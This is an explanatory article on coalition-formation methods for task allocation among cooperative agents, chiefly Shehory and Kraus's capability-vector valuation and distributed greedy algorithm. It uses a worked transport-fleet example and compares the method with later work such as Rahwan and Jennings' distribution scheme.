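# Task allocation through agent coalition formation: the Shehory and Kraus methods, unequal capabilities and the value of tasks

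## What problem were Shehory and Kraus trying to solve?

Coalition formation is a topic in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how several independent programs or robots can act together. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus applied it to dividing up work. Their paper *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (1995) starts with a set of agents and a list of jobs, some too big for any one agent. Shehory and Kraus wanted the agents to decide among themselves, without a central dispatcher, which of them should work together on which job.

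A transport company might own trucks, lift trucks, cranes and planes, which differ in what they can carry. If it receives an order for 10,000 flowers, several groups of vehicles could deliver them, at different costs. A plane with a truck at each end may be faster but more expensive than a line of trucks with one lift truck. The cheapest group for the flowers may still be the wrong choice for the company, because a crane used for the flowers is unavailable for every other order that day.

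An *agent* is anything that can decide and act by itself, here a vehicle and the software that controls it. A *task* is a job that needs certain abilities in certain amounts, such as delivering the flowers. A *coalition* is a group of agents, or a single agent, working on one task. The *coalition structure* is the full set of coalitions, with the task that each one takes. If a truck and a lift truck take the flowers while a crane and a plane take a spare turbine, those two groups and their tasks make up the coalition structure. Some authors use the term only for the division of the agents into groups, as Shehory did with Sandholm, Larson and colleagues in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1998).

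### Tasks that one agent cannot take on

By 1995 the field already had a well-known method for allocating tasks, which Smith (1980) modelled on commercial tendering in *The Contract Net Protocol*. An agent with a task to assign acts as its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Other agents check whether they meet the conditions and rank the announcements they have received. When an agent becomes idle, it bids on the task that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. No agent is permanently in charge, because a contractor may split its task, announce the parts and become the manager for those.

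Each contract, however, links exactly two agents. For this reason, Zlotkin and Rosenschein class the protocol as bilateral in *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (1994), however many agents take part. Smith thought it best suited to problems that break up into "relatively independent subtasks", which separate agents can carry out with little communication. The flowers can be divided this way, with ten trucks taking a thousand each under ten contracts. But if two cranes must lift a generator at the same moment, the manager can't divide the job into parts that one crane could do alone. If the manager announces the lift as a whole, neither crane meets the conditions. A bid from one crane is useless unless the other bids too, so somebody has to assess the two cranes together.

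In Smith's own worked example, a network of sensors maps road traffic, and the manager does judge bidders as a group. It needs readings from a whole area, so it picks a set with a good spread of positions and a mix of sensor types. But each sensor then holds its own contract and gathers its own readings, and for each type of task, the user must write a new rule for picking a good set. The protocol has no general method for comparing groups when several tasks need the same agents.

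Shehory and Kraus wanted a method for allocating tasks to groups of agents. Their 1995 abstract covers both tasks that one agent can't do alone and tasks that one agent could do but a group could do more efficiently.

### Whose goal the agents serve

The transport company owns all its vehicles, so a crane has no separate interests. Researchers of the period called this arrangement distributed problem solving, in which agents decide separately but serve a common goal, and only the total result counts. Self-interested agents, by contrast, typically represent different owners, and each pursues its own return. The task-allocation methods assume a common goal. Shehory and Kraus state this outright in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents* (1996), and Sandholm and colleagues describe the 1995 algorithm in the same terms.

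Assuming that agents have a common goal makes it much simpler to decide which coalition to form. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example with three agents on a grid, each with a hole to fill that would take it seven steps alone. If all three cooperate, they save 17 steps in total. If agent 1 pairs up with either of the others, the pair saves 12. But agent 1 itself saves 4 steps in the group of three and 6 in a pair, so a selfish agent 1 chooses a pair, and the total saving drops by 5. Agents with a common goal would form the group of three because it saves the most steps overall.

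Side payments would help in that case, but not in every case. In a second example from the same paper, three agents deliver letters. Any two who pool their letters save 3 units of travel, and all three together save 4. Each pair must receive at least 3, or it would do better by leaving the group. These three requirements add up to 9 and count each agent twice, so the three agents need at least 4.5 in total. They have only 4 to share, so no division is stable.

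*Coalition Structure Generation*, a 2015 survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, divides coalition formation into three activities: forming the groups, planning the work inside each group, and dividing the reward among the members. Agents with a common goal don't need to divide the reward, so the instability in the letters example disappears. But this approach depends on agents reporting their abilities honestly and accepting whatever job the calculation gives them. That is reasonable for one firm's fleet, but much less so for a market of rival hauliers.

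### Why one large group is not always best

If cooperation helps, why not put every vehicle in the same group? Much of the earlier theory in effect did so. A setting is *superadditive* when a merger of two separate groups never loses anything. In symbols, for any two groups S and T with no member in common,

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T),

where v is the value that a group can achieve. The usual argument for this property is that the merged group can always carry on as before, with its two halves ignoring each other. Where superadditivity holds, one group of all the agents is at least as good as any other arrangement, and nobody has to search for the best one. Their own earlier paper, Shehory and Kraus (1993), in *Coalition formation among autonomous agents*, kept to settings of this kind.

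The argument assumes that coordination takes no time or resources, which is rarely true. Sandholm and colleagues point out that communication uses resources and that planning for a large group is difficult and may take more time than the agents have. Firms that coordinate may also face antitrust penalties.

In task allocation, merging groups can also reduce their earnings because each coalition takes on only one task, and this reason is probably more important. Suppose two trucks could each earn 5 on separate deliveries, for a total of 10. If they form a single coalition, they make only one delivery, and they earn less than they would apart unless that delivery is worth at least 10. So it matters how many groups there are and who is in them, and Shehory and Kraus say explicitly in their 1996 paper that their algorithms are for settings that are not superadditive.

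### Partitions, covers and the cost of searching

Stripped of its trucks, the choice of groups resembles two standard problems in combinatorics. Take four agents, numbered 1 to 4, and suppose that only four groups are worth considering:

| Group | Cost |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 5 |
| {3, 4} | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 |
| {4} | 6 |

In *set partitioning*, the aim is to find the selection of groups with the lowest total cost in which every agent appears exactly once. The two selections that qualify are {1, 2} with {3, 4}, which has a total cost of 8, and {1, 2, 3} with {4}, which has a total cost of 10. In *set covering*, every agent must appear at least once and may appear in more than one group. This also allows {1, 2, 3} with {3, 4}, which has agent 3 in both groups and a total cost of 7.

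The coalitions must cover the agents, not the tasks. Partitioning fits a company in which each vehicle joins only one group. Covering is closer to a company in which a large truck can give half its space to flowers and half to something else, so that it belongs to two groups. Shehory and Kraus took up overlapping groups in 1996 because limiting each agent to one coalition can waste resources and capabilities.

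Four agents can be divided into groups in 15 ways, few enough for a person to check by hand. Ten agents can be divided in 115,975 ways, and fifteen in more than 1.3 billion. Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for listing every division at about 15 agents. These counts don't include the ways to assign tasks to the groups.

Better search methods help only so far, because both problems are *NP-hard*. Roughly, nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and such a method would also solve a very large family of other hard problems. The difficulty remains even if a computer can look up the value of any coalition instantly. Rahwan and colleagues show this using a known hard problem, deciding whether a collection of sets contains q sets that do not overlap. They treat each set in the collection as a coalition worth 1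 and every other coalition as worth 0. A coalition structure worth at least q then exists exactly when the collection contains q sets that do not overlap, so a fast way to find the best coalition structure would also be a fast way to solve the set problem.

Shehory and Kraus therefore gave up on always finding the best solution. Their algorithms instead have a *ratio bound*, a guaranteed limit on how many times worse than the best solution the result can be. If the best selection costs 8, an algorithm with a ratio bound of 2 never returns one that costs more than 16. They are also *anytime* algorithms, which have a usable answer if they must stop early and tend to have a better one the longer they run. This helps a firm that can't wait long for an answer because it has cut flowers on the loading dock.

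### Values and rankings

All of this arithmetic requires *cardinal values*, which are numbers whose size matters, so they can be added and their differences compared. An *ordinal ranking* only orders options from better to worse, without showing how much better one is than another.

Suppose a family ranks four outings in the order zoo, beach, museum, park. On Saturday they have time for either the zoo and the park or the beach and the museum. They cannot tell from the ranking alone which pair is better. If the outings are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 to them, the beach and the museum are better, by 17 to 11. If the outings are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1, the ranking is the same but the zoo and the park are better, by 11 to 7.

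Choosing a coalition structure is like choosing between those pairs, but with more outings. Rahwan and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume a coalition structure is worth the sum of its coalitions' values. Adding the values requires them to be cardinal and on a common scale, so that a point gained on the flowers equals a point lost on the turbine. Shehory and Kraus assume that such values exist and that all the agents accept them.

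Smith had doubted something close to this fifteen years earlier. In a footnote, he argued that a single numerical priority is not, in general, enough for bidders to rank the tasks on offer, because it assumes that all agents agree on what is important and that importance can be measured on one dimension. The agents in his traffic network did not agree, since the sensors preferred the nearest manager and the managers wanted good coverage of their area. The Contract Net could still work because each agent only had to rank the offers in front of it. Finding the best total over many groups requires values that can be added together, so separate private rankings are not enough.

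### The papers

The seven-page 1995 paper gives the basic method and appeared that August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The 1996 paper, which appeared in December at the International Conference on Multiagent Systems, extends the work to overlapping coalitions and to tasks that must follow an order. Another 1996 paper by the same pair, which later authors often cite, is separate work on self-interested agents. In May 1998 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the full account, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*. Its 36 pages cover separate coalitions, overlapping coalitions and ordered tasks, and then discuss how to run the methods in an open system that changes over time. The abstract reports proofs, simulations and an implementation in an agent system.

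Rahwan and colleagues count Shehory and Kraus, along with Ketchpel and with Zlotkin and Rosenschein, as arguably the first in the multi-agent community to study algorithms for coalition formation. Earlier work had mostly analysed which divisions of the reward would be stable. The journal article has 918 citations in Scopus, and the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) gave Shehory and Kraus its 2014 Influential Paper Award for it (*Awards*, 2014). A 1983 article by Davis and Smith on the negotiation idea behind the Contract Net was among the 2006 winners.

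## How do the methods represent unequal capabilities and put a value on a coalition?

Each coalition needs a numerical value before anyone can add the values up. A dispatcher could estimate a few values by hand, but twenty vehicles can form more than a million different groups. In their 1995 paper, Shehory and Kraus calculate the values from much less information: what each agent can do, what each task needs, and what each kind of ability is worth.

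### Capability vectors

Each agent has a *capability vector*, a list of non-negative numbers, one for each ability. Each task has a list of the same length giving the amount of each ability it needs. Suppose a transport firm tracks two abilities, carrying volume and lifting. It has two trucks of different sizes (A1 and A2), a crane (A3), a small truck with its own hoist (A4), and two jobs (t1 and t2).

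| | Volume | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| A1 has | 4 | 0 |
| A2 has | 3 | 0 |
| A3 has | 0 | 2 |
| A4 has | 2 | 1 |
| t1 needs | 6 | 1 |
| t2 needs | 2 | 1 |

A coalition's capabilities are the sum of its members' vectors, entry by entry. A1 and A4 together have (4, 0) + (2, 1) = (6, 1). A coalition C can carry out a task t if it has enough of every ability:

B_i(C) ≥ b_i(t) for every ability i,

where B_i(C) is the coalition's total of ability i and b_i(t) is the amount that the task needs.

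A1 and A4 together have exactly the capabilities t1 requires. A1 and A2 have more than enough volume but can't lift anything, and extra volume doesn't make up for that. A2 and A4 are one unit of volume short. Four agents can form 15 coalitions, of which five can do t1 and eleven can do t2.

The test excludes only groups that are too weak. A coalition that passes still passes when another agent joins, so all four vehicles together pass for t2, even though A4 could do it alone. The firm needs another way to decide which of the eleven groups to send.

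Roboticists still use vectors of this kind. In *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation*, Park, Ravichandar and Hutchinson (2026) give each robot in a simulated warehouse a list of "traits" and each task a list of the minimum amounts it requires. Their planner then assigns and schedules the tasks within the limits of the robots' batteries.

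### From capabilities to money

Shehory and Kraus convert volume and lifting into money to compare them. The simplest conversion is a fixed price per unit, say 1 for volume and 2 for lifting. The abilities that t1 needs are then worth 6 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 8, and those that t2 needs are worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

The valuation of a coalition has four steps:

1. Add up the members' capabilities.
2. Find the open tasks for which the total is sufficient.
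3. For each of these tasks, add up the worth of the capabilities that the task uses, and subtract the worth of the capabilities that the coalition has left over.
4. Take the highest result. This is the *coalition value*.

Here are the results for four of the coalitions, each with its best task:

| Coalition | Task | Total capabilities | Worth of what the task uses | Worth of what is left over | Value |
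|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A4 | t1 | (6, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A1 + A2 + A3 | t1 | (7, 2) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| A4 | t2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A2 + A3 | t2 | (3, 2) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Without the subtraction, A1 + A4 and A1 + A2 + A3 would both be worth 8 on t1, and the firm would have no reason to prefer the smaller group. But A1 + A2 + A3 has one spare unit each of volume and lifting. The subtraction counts this spare capacity as a loss because an agent in the basic method can join only one coalition, so no other group can use it.

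This is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but Shehory and Kraus remarked that the subtraction was untested. It is unclear how much an idle unit should count. They subtract as much for an idle unit as they add for a unit in use. If an idle unit counted double, A1 + A2 + A3 would be worth 8 − 6 = 2 on t1 and would fall behind A4 on t2, which has no idle units and stays at 4. A method that picks the best coalitions first could therefore make a different choice depending on this untested weight.

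The 1995 valuation also differs from ordinary accounting in that it counts the resources in use as income and the idle ones as the cost. In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, the journal version of their 1998 paper, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) instead define a coalition's monetary value as the money it receives from outside for its tasks minus the cost of the resources it uses.

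With fixed prices, the formula has a shorter form that makes its behaviour easier to see. Write W(t) for the worth of the abilities that a task needs, and W(C) for the worth of everything that the coalition has. The leftovers are worth W(C) − W(t), so

value of C on t = W(t) − (W(C) − W(t)) = 2W(t) − W(C).

For a given task, then, the best coalition is the one with the least total capability that can still do it. A coalition has a negative value if its capabilities are worth more than twice as much as its task. For example, A2 + A3 + A4 has capabilities worth 11, so its value on t2 is 8 − 11 = −3. Since W(C) doesn't depend on the task, a coalition does best with the highest-priced task it can do. A1 + A4, for instance, has a value of 8 on t1 and 0 on t2.

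However, the formula can't always distinguish between whole coalition structures. If A1 + A4 take t1 and A2 + A3 take t2, the total is 8 + 1 = 9. If A1 + A2 + A3 take t1 and A4 takes t2, the total is also 5 + 4 = 9. The same four vehicles do the same two jobs in both cases, so the total idle capacity is the same and only its distribution between the groups changes.

### What the arithmetic assumes

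For these sums to describe a real fleet, several things have to be true:

- Abilities come in measurable amounts.
- The amounts add up within a coalition.
- Abilities are transferable, so it makes no difference which member has them.
- The agents know one another's capabilities and what each task needs.
- The agents report their capabilities truthfully.
- One price list holds for every agent and every task.
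- The value of a coalition depends on which task it takes.

Skill at translation or negotiation is harder to measure than volume or weight, so designers often record only whether an agent has such an ability. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) does this for networks of AI agents that recruit help from one another. A task might need two agents with one capability and three with another, and a coalition qualifies if it contains enough agents of each sort. This is the same entry-by-entry test, with a count of agents in place of an amount of ability. As a result, a barely competent agent counts as much as an excellent one.

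Additivity is more doubtful, even for abilities that are easy to measure. Park and Hutchinson's group, in the warehouse work, separates traits that a team can build up together from those that every member must have individually. If robot n contributes an amount q_n of some trait, the team's level y is

y = Σ q_n for a cumulative trait, and y = min q_n for a noncumulative one.

Suppose two robots have traction of 3 and 5, and the task needs 6. If they only have to pull a load together, their total of 8 is enough. If each robot has to climb a slippery ramp by itself, the team is limited by its lowest traction, 3, and fails. Adding a robot never reduces the total, but it can reduce the minimum and make a capable team incapable. As Park and colleagues point out, the same trait can be cumulative for one task and noncumulative for another. Giving each ability a single label for all tasks would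 therefore not work.

They also criticise earlier trait-based methods for leaving out time. A robot may carry enough water for a fire but release it too slowly to be useful. Adding a second robot can get the job done sooner, but a vector of fixed amounts doesn't capture that benefit. In the 1995 valuation, the second robot's spare water would only lower the coalition's value.

Some combinations work badly for reasons that don't appear in any list of amounts. Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2013), in *Synergy Graphs for Configuring Robot Team Members*, studied robots assembled from modules such as motors, cameras and drills. Faster motors are generally an advantage, but on a robot that navigates by camera they can blur the picture and make it perform worse. To represent this, they place the modules on a graph in which a short distance means that two modules work well together. The contribution of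 a pair is

φ(d) × (C_1 + C_2),

where C_1 and C_2 are the modules' individual capabilities, d is the distance between them, and φ is a function that never increases with distance. With φ(d) = 1/d, two modules with average capabilities of 4 and 6 contribute 10 at a distance of 1 but only 2 at a distance of 5. Simple addition would give 10 both times. Each robot pair has its own distances too, so two good robots can make a poor team.

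This extra realism requires data that a firm can't read off a specification sheet, as it can a truck's volume. It has to watch teams at work to find out which modules suit each other. Liemhetcharat and Veloso wrote an algorithm that learns the graph from the performance of a small set of teams, and they treat each capability as a random variable because the same team doesn't perform equally well every time. But they assume that a separate yes-or-no function for whether a team can do the task at all is already given. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still lists identifying which combinations of capabilities make a task feasible, when no single robot can do it, as an open research problem. It also separates choosing a group of warehouse robots from getting the group to carry the load, and a sum of capability vectors helps only with choosing the group.

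Capabilities must also be transferable, a condition that is easy to confuse with additivity. In the example, A4's hoist has to load the goods that travel in A1 as well as those in A4. That works if the two can park side by side, but a camera fixed to one robot may be no use to another. This difficulty led later researchers to a different model.

### Knowing the capabilities, and reporting them

Testing whether a coalition can perform a task requires exact figures for the coalition's capabilities and the task's requirements. In *Coordination of Heterogeneous Teams with Uncertain Task Requirements* (2026), the agents initially know only how likely each task is to require each capability. Scouts travel around a map, discover what the tasks within view require, and share this with all the other agents at once, so the rest of the team can go where it is useful.

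This kind of uncertainty would also make spare capacity useful. Suppose t2 might need two units of lifting instead of one. A4 has only one, so it could arrive and be unable to do the job, while A2 + A3 could do it either way. The 1995 valuation gives A4 a value of 4 and A2 + A3 a value of 1 because it counts the crane's second unit of lifting as waste, even though t2 might need that unit.

Truthful reporting is a separate assumption, because an agent may know its own capabilities and still misstate them. Yagodnick and Rosenschein, in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, noted that most work on coalitions had assumed either complete knowledge or truthful agents, and studied whether agents could gain by lying. If the vehicles had different owners, and each owner earned a fee when its vehicle was chosen, the owners could cheat in two obvious ways.

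An owner could exaggerate an agent's capabilities. If A2's owner claims a volume of 4 instead of 3, then A2 + A4 appears to have (6, 1) and a value of 8 on t1, the same as A1 + A4. If the firm sends A2 and A4, they will be one unit of volume short.

Less obviously, an owner could understate what its agent can do. If A3's owner reports only one of its two units of lifting, the apparent worth of the capabilities of A1 + A2 + A3 falls from 11 to 9, and the group's value on t1 rises from 5 to 7. The group can still do the job, so the understatement might go unnoticed. Understating works only because the formula subtracts the worth of leftover capabilities, and hidden capacity isn't counted among them.

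### One price list

Besides converting units, the prices affect which coalitions rank highest. If lifting is priced at 4 per unit instead of 2, A4's value on t2 rises from 4 to 6. The value of A1 + A2 + A3 on t1 stays at 5, because the group uses one unit of lifting and leaves one idle, so the price increase cancels out. A4 on t2 is then worth more than A1 + A2 + A3 on t1, although the vehicles and jobs haven't changed.

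A single firm can use what it pays to hire a crane as the price of lifting. But a fixed price gives every unit the same value, wherever it is and however many there are, so the last free crane on a busy day is valued the same as one of ten standing idle in the yard. The agents must also accept the same prices, or they will calculate different values for the same coalition even if they share a goal.

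### How this differs from a characteristic function

Most coalition theory starts with a *characteristic function*, which gives each coalition one number as its value. Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, state the current form of the defining condition, which is that a coalition's value depends only on the agents in it. A game with n agents has 2^n − 1 values, so 15 numbers completely describe a game with four agents. This description doesn't include tasks. Dang and Jennings (2006), in *Coalition structure generation in task-based settings*, considered this a serious limitation because it makes the theory harder to apply.

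Giving each coalition the value of its best task brings the 1995 valuation into this form, but only until a coalition takes a task. A1 + A4 would get 8, A4 would get 4, and so on. If another coalition then takes t1, the best that A1 + A4 can do is t2, and its value falls from 8 to 0, even though neither agent has changed. A characteristic function doesn't allow a coalition's value to depend on what agents outside it do.

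Game theory has a broader model, the *partition function game*, in which a coalition's value can also depend on how the other agents have grouped themselves, as Payne and Riley explain. That model isn't quite enough here, because the value also depends on which task the other group chooses. Suppose the groups are A1 + A4 and A2 + A3. If A1 + A4 take t1, then A2 + A3 can do t2 for a value of 1. If A1 + A4 take t2, A2 + A3 have nothing to do, because they are too small for t1. The grouping is the same in both cases, so the coalition structure has to include the tasks as well as the groups.

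A 1999 paper by Sandholm, Shehory and colleagues states that Shehory's task-allocation work with Kraus does not solve characteristic function games. It gives three reasons: a coalition may have several values for different tasks, the values depend on one another, and they have a special structure.

The special structure is an advantage. In a general characteristic function game, a group's value may be unrelated to the values of its members or of similar groups, so it has to be looked up. In the transport example, every value can be calculated from the vehicles' capabilities, the tasks' requirements and the prices. With twenty vehicles, two abilities and two tasks, this takes 40 + 4 + 2 = 46 numbers, whereas a characteristic function for twenty agents needs 1,048,575. Sandholm and colleagues suggest that such structure may let an algorithm guarantee a reasonable result with less searching,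 but they also warn that having several values per coalition may make the problem harder. A theorem about characteristic function games doesn't automatically apply to the methods of Shehory and Kraus.

### Urgent tasks that need very little

The methods so far use the price list to set the value of every task. Service and Adams (2011), in *Coalition formation for task allocation*, object that this confuses the abilities a task requires with its importance. Moving an injured person may require very little carrying capacity and be far more urgent than any other task, but a value based on required abilities would rank it near the bottom.

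We can add such a task to the example as t3, which needs one unit of volume and one of lifting, worth 3 in total. A4 can do t3 with one unit of volume left over, so its value for the task is 3 − 1 = 2. Its value for delivering the goods in t2 is 4. Under step 4 of the valuation, A4 therefore delivers the goods while the injured person waits.

Changing the prices would not fix this. A higher price for lifting raises the worth of t3, but it raises t2 by the same amount, since both need one unit. No set of non-negative prices can make t3 worth more than t2, because t3 needs less volume and no more lifting. If a crate needs the same volume and lifting as the injured person, the two tasks have identical vectors and must have the same worth at any prices. The vectors don't contain the information that would distinguish them. I think a defender of the 1995 method could fairly reply that for a haulage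 firm, which charges by volume and weight, a bigger job usually does bring in more money. The problem arises when the method is applied to settings very unlike haulage, such as search and rescue.

Service and Adams address this by giving each task a *task utility*, a number set in advance for completing it, regardless of the abilities it needs. The capability vectors are then used only to determine which coalitions can do the task. If the operators set the utility of t3 (the injured person) at 50 and that of t2 at 4, a coalition that can do either will choose t3.

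Task utilities also change how waste is counted. Suppose t1 and t2 have utilities of 8 and 4, ignoring t3. A1 + A4 and A1 + A2 + A3 now both score 8 for t1, because leftover capacity is not subtracted. But if all four vehicles go to t1, t2 remains undone and the total is 8 instead of 12. Idle capacity lowers the total only when another task could have used it, which seems a better account of waste than a fixed deduction for every spare unit.

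Someone still has to choose the 50. A firm that uses prices can consult the market for cranes, but an operator who sets utilities has to decide how many deliveries an injured person is worth. A ranking of the tasks doesn't give that number.

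## How do the agents share the calculations and choose coalitions?

In Shehory and Kraus's 1995 method, the agents themselves use the capability vectors and the price list to work out what each coalition is worth, and then choose which coalitions to form. They first divide the calculations among themselves, then form coalitions one at a time, starting with the one that scores best. If one computer at the depot did all this work, every vehicle would have to wait for it, and the whole fleet would stop if it broke down. The version described here is for disjoint coalitions, where each agent joins only one.

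### Sharing out the valuations

The first stage needs a *size limit*, k, which is the largest number of agents that one coalition may have. Rahwan and Jennings (2007), in *An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents*, restate the steps from the 1998 article, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, and note that the 1995 version differs only slightly. Each agent does the following:

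1. It lists every coalition of up to k members that includes itself.
2. It contacts another agent that appears somewhere in the list.
3. It commits to valuing some of the coalitions that contain them both, and tells the other agent which ones. It moves these from the list to a permanent record of its commitments.
4. It strikes out any coalitions that other agents have told it they will value.
5. It calculates the values it has committed to, and goes back to step 2 until there is nobody left to contact.

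In the transport example with k = 3, there are 14 coalitions: four single vehicles, six pairs and four groups of three. Each vehicle lists seven of them. The four lists have 28 entries in total, so each coalition appears twice on average, and the striking out should remove the repeated entries.

This removes only some of the duplicate calculations. Suppose A1 contacts A2 first and commits to valuing A1 + A2 + A3. A2 strikes that coalition out, but A3 keeps it, because A1 told only A2. When A3 contacts A2 later, it can commit to the same coalition, so A1 and A3 both calculate its value as 5. The duplicate wastes time but doesn't affect the result. Pairs are duplicated only if the two members contact each other at the same moment, because otherwise the agent that commits to the calculation tells the only other member. In larger coalitions, more members may not have heard about the commitment.

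### Choosing the coalitions

In the second stage, the agents work with costs instead of values. The *coalition cost* is the reciprocal of the coalition value, and the *coalition weight* is the cost divided by the number of members:

w(C) = 1 / (V(C) × |C|),

where V(C) is the coalition's value and |C| is the number of agents in it. A low weight is good. The agents then go through a series of rounds:

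1. Each agent finds the lowest weight among the coalitions that it valued, and announces it.
2. All the agents pick the lowest of the announced weights. They have all heard the same numbers, so they make the same choice without anyone in charge. (If there is a tie, they need a common rule for breaking it.)
3. The members of the chosen coalition form it and take its best task.
4. The other agents delete that task, along with every coalition that contains a departed member.
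5. They recalculate the value of any remaining coalition that was counting on the deleted task.

The rounds end when every agent is in a coalition, when no tasks are left, or when no remaining coalition has a positive value.

In the first round of the example, seven of the 14 coalitions have a positive value:

| Coalition | Best task | Value | Cost | Members | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A4 | t1 | 8 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/16 |
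| A1 + A2 + A3 | t1 | 5 | 1/5 | 3 | 1/15 |
| A1 + A2 + A4 | t1 | 5 | 1/5 | 3 | 1/15 |
| A1 + A3 + A4 | t1 | 4 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/12 |
| A4 | t2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| A2 + A3 | t2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| A2 + A4 | t2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

A1 + A4 have the lowest weight by a small margin, and they take t1. That leaves A2, A3 and the smaller job, t2. Neither vehicle can do t2 alone, but their coalition has a value of 1 and a weight of 1/2, and they take the job. Every vehicle now has a job, and the process stops after two rounds.

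The agents had nothing to recalculate here, because t2 was the best task for A2 + A3 from the start. Suppose the firm also owns a fifth vehicle, A5, with capabilities (6, 1). On its own, A5 is worth 8 on t1, the same as A1 + A4. Once A1 + A4 have taken t1, only t2 is left for A5, and its value there is 0. Without the recalculation, A5 would keep its old weight of 1/8 for t1 and would be chosen ahead of A2 + A3.

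The firm sends A1 and A4 to t1, although A5 could do the job alone for the same value, because dividing by the number of members gives the pair a weight of 1/16 and A5 a weight of 1/8. Dividing makes sense in set partitioning, where cost per agent placed is a natural measure. In terms of values, however, the coalition with the lowest weight is the one with the highest product of value and number of members. A coalition of three vehicles worth 6 has a product of 18, so it would beat A1 and A4, who are worth 8 but have a product of 16.

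The last stopping condition can also leave a task undone when free vehicles could do it. If the crane, A3, could lift three units instead of two, A2 + A3 would have more spare capacity, and their value on t2 would fall from 1 to −1. The process would then end after the first round with t2 undone. The deduction for idle capacity causes this, but it leaves a customer without a delivery only in the second stage.

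The method is *anytime* because it forms coalitions in rounds. If the agents have to stop after the first round, A1 and A4 are already working on t1, which accounts for 8 of the final total of 9. The best-scoring coalitions form first, so the ones the firm loses by stopping early tend to be less valuable. If the agents stop during the first stage, however, the firm has no coalitions at all. Sandholm and colleagues also call their algorithm anytime, but it searches differently. It always has a complete coalition structure and replaces it whenever it finds a better one, whereas the 1995 method adds coalitions to an unfinished structure and never removes any.

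### What the size limit gains and loses

With n agents and a size limit of k, the number of possible coalitions is

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of n. For a fixed k, this sum grows no faster than a constant multiple of n^k. That is *polynomial* growth, which is far slower than the doubling with every extra agent that happens without a limit:

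| Agents | Up to 3 members | Up to 5 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 175 | 637 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 21,699 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 166,750 | 79,375,495 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The agents have to check each coalition against each of the m tasks, so the running time is of order n^k × m. The second stage doesn't change this, because each round uses up a task, so there are at most m rounds, and the lists the agents search never grow. Doubling the number of vehicles multiplies the work by about eight if k = 3 and 32 if k = 5, so a polynomial running time is only reassuring when k is small. A hundred vehicles in groups of up to five already have 79 million coalitions to value.

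Limiting coalitions to k agents means that no task needing more than k agents will be done. Suppose t1 needed nine units of volume instead of six. A1, A2 and A4 together have exactly nine, so they would take it if k were 3. With k = 2, no permitted coalition is big enough. A4 would do t2 alone, and the other three vehicles would stand idle even though they could have helped with t1. A firm that knows its largest order can set k high enough to cover it, but it must then also calculate the values of all the large coalitions that it will never need for small orders.

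Very large coalitions are often poor choices anyway because they take so much effort to coordinate, so the loss from limiting coalition size may be modest, but this isn't guaranteed. Sandholm and colleagues proved that, when coalition values can be anything, an algorithm can't bound how far its result falls short of the best total unless it has seen the value of every coalition, because any coalition it skips could be worth arbitrarily more than the rest. A guarantee for a method with a size limit therefore has to be relative to the best structure within that limit.

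### Sharing the work without messages

Rahwan and Jennings kept the idea of sharing the valuations but removed the negotiation. In their scheme, each agent works out its own share from a rule that all the agents know, using only the number of agents, the permitted coalition sizes and its own position when the agents are ordered by identification number.

For each size, the rule puts all the coalitions in a fixed order. The six pairs in the transport example come out like this:

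A3 + A4, A2 + A4, A2 + A3, A1 + A4, A1 + A3, A1 + A2.

The four vehicles share six pairs, so each values one and two are left over. A1 values the first pair in the list, A2 the second, A3 the third and A4 the fourth. To assign the leftovers, all the agents keep track of the same pointer, which starts at A1. A1 and A2 therefore take one leftover pair each, and the pointer moves to A3, which will take the next leftover. Across all coalition sizes, the agents' total numbers of valuations differ by at most one.

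The full list of coalitions gets very large, so an agent finds its share by counting instead of storing the list. For example, six agents can form 15 coalitions of four. In the fixed order, the first coalition has agent 3 as its lowest-numbered member, the next four have agent 2, and the last ten have agent 1. Each agent's share is two coalitions, so agent 4's share ends at position 8. The coalition there must contain agent 1, and it is the third of the ten that do. The same kind of count for the other three members gives {1, 3, 4, 6}. All the counts are entries in Pascal's triangle, which gives the number of ways to choose some items from a larger set. From {1, 3, 4, 6}, the agent uses a simple rule to work out the coalition before it, and so on back to the start of its share, so it only has to remember one coalition at a time.

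Rahwan and Jennings compared this with the older scheme for 10 to 25 agents. With 25, they found:

| | Shehory and Kraus | Rahwan and Jennings |
|---|---|---|
| Time to share out the work | 108.72 s | 0.02 s |
| Redundant calculations | 383,229,848 | 0 |
| Bytes sent between agents | 1,146,989,648 | 0 |
| Memory for each agent's list | 67,108,864 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Gap between largest and smallest share | 85,817 | 1 |

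The new scheme took less than 0.02% of the time. The times cover only sharing out the calculations, but the redundant calculations would also make the valuations slower. Twenty-five agents can form 33,554,431 coalitions, so under the old scheme the agents calculated each value 12.4 times on average. If each agent had valued every coalition it belonged to without contacting the others, there would have been 385,875,969 redundant calculations. More than a gigabyte of messages therefore prevented less than 1% of the duplication. With ten agents, the messages prevented about 17% of it. The gap between the shares in the table is small compared with the more than 16 million values each agent had to calculate.

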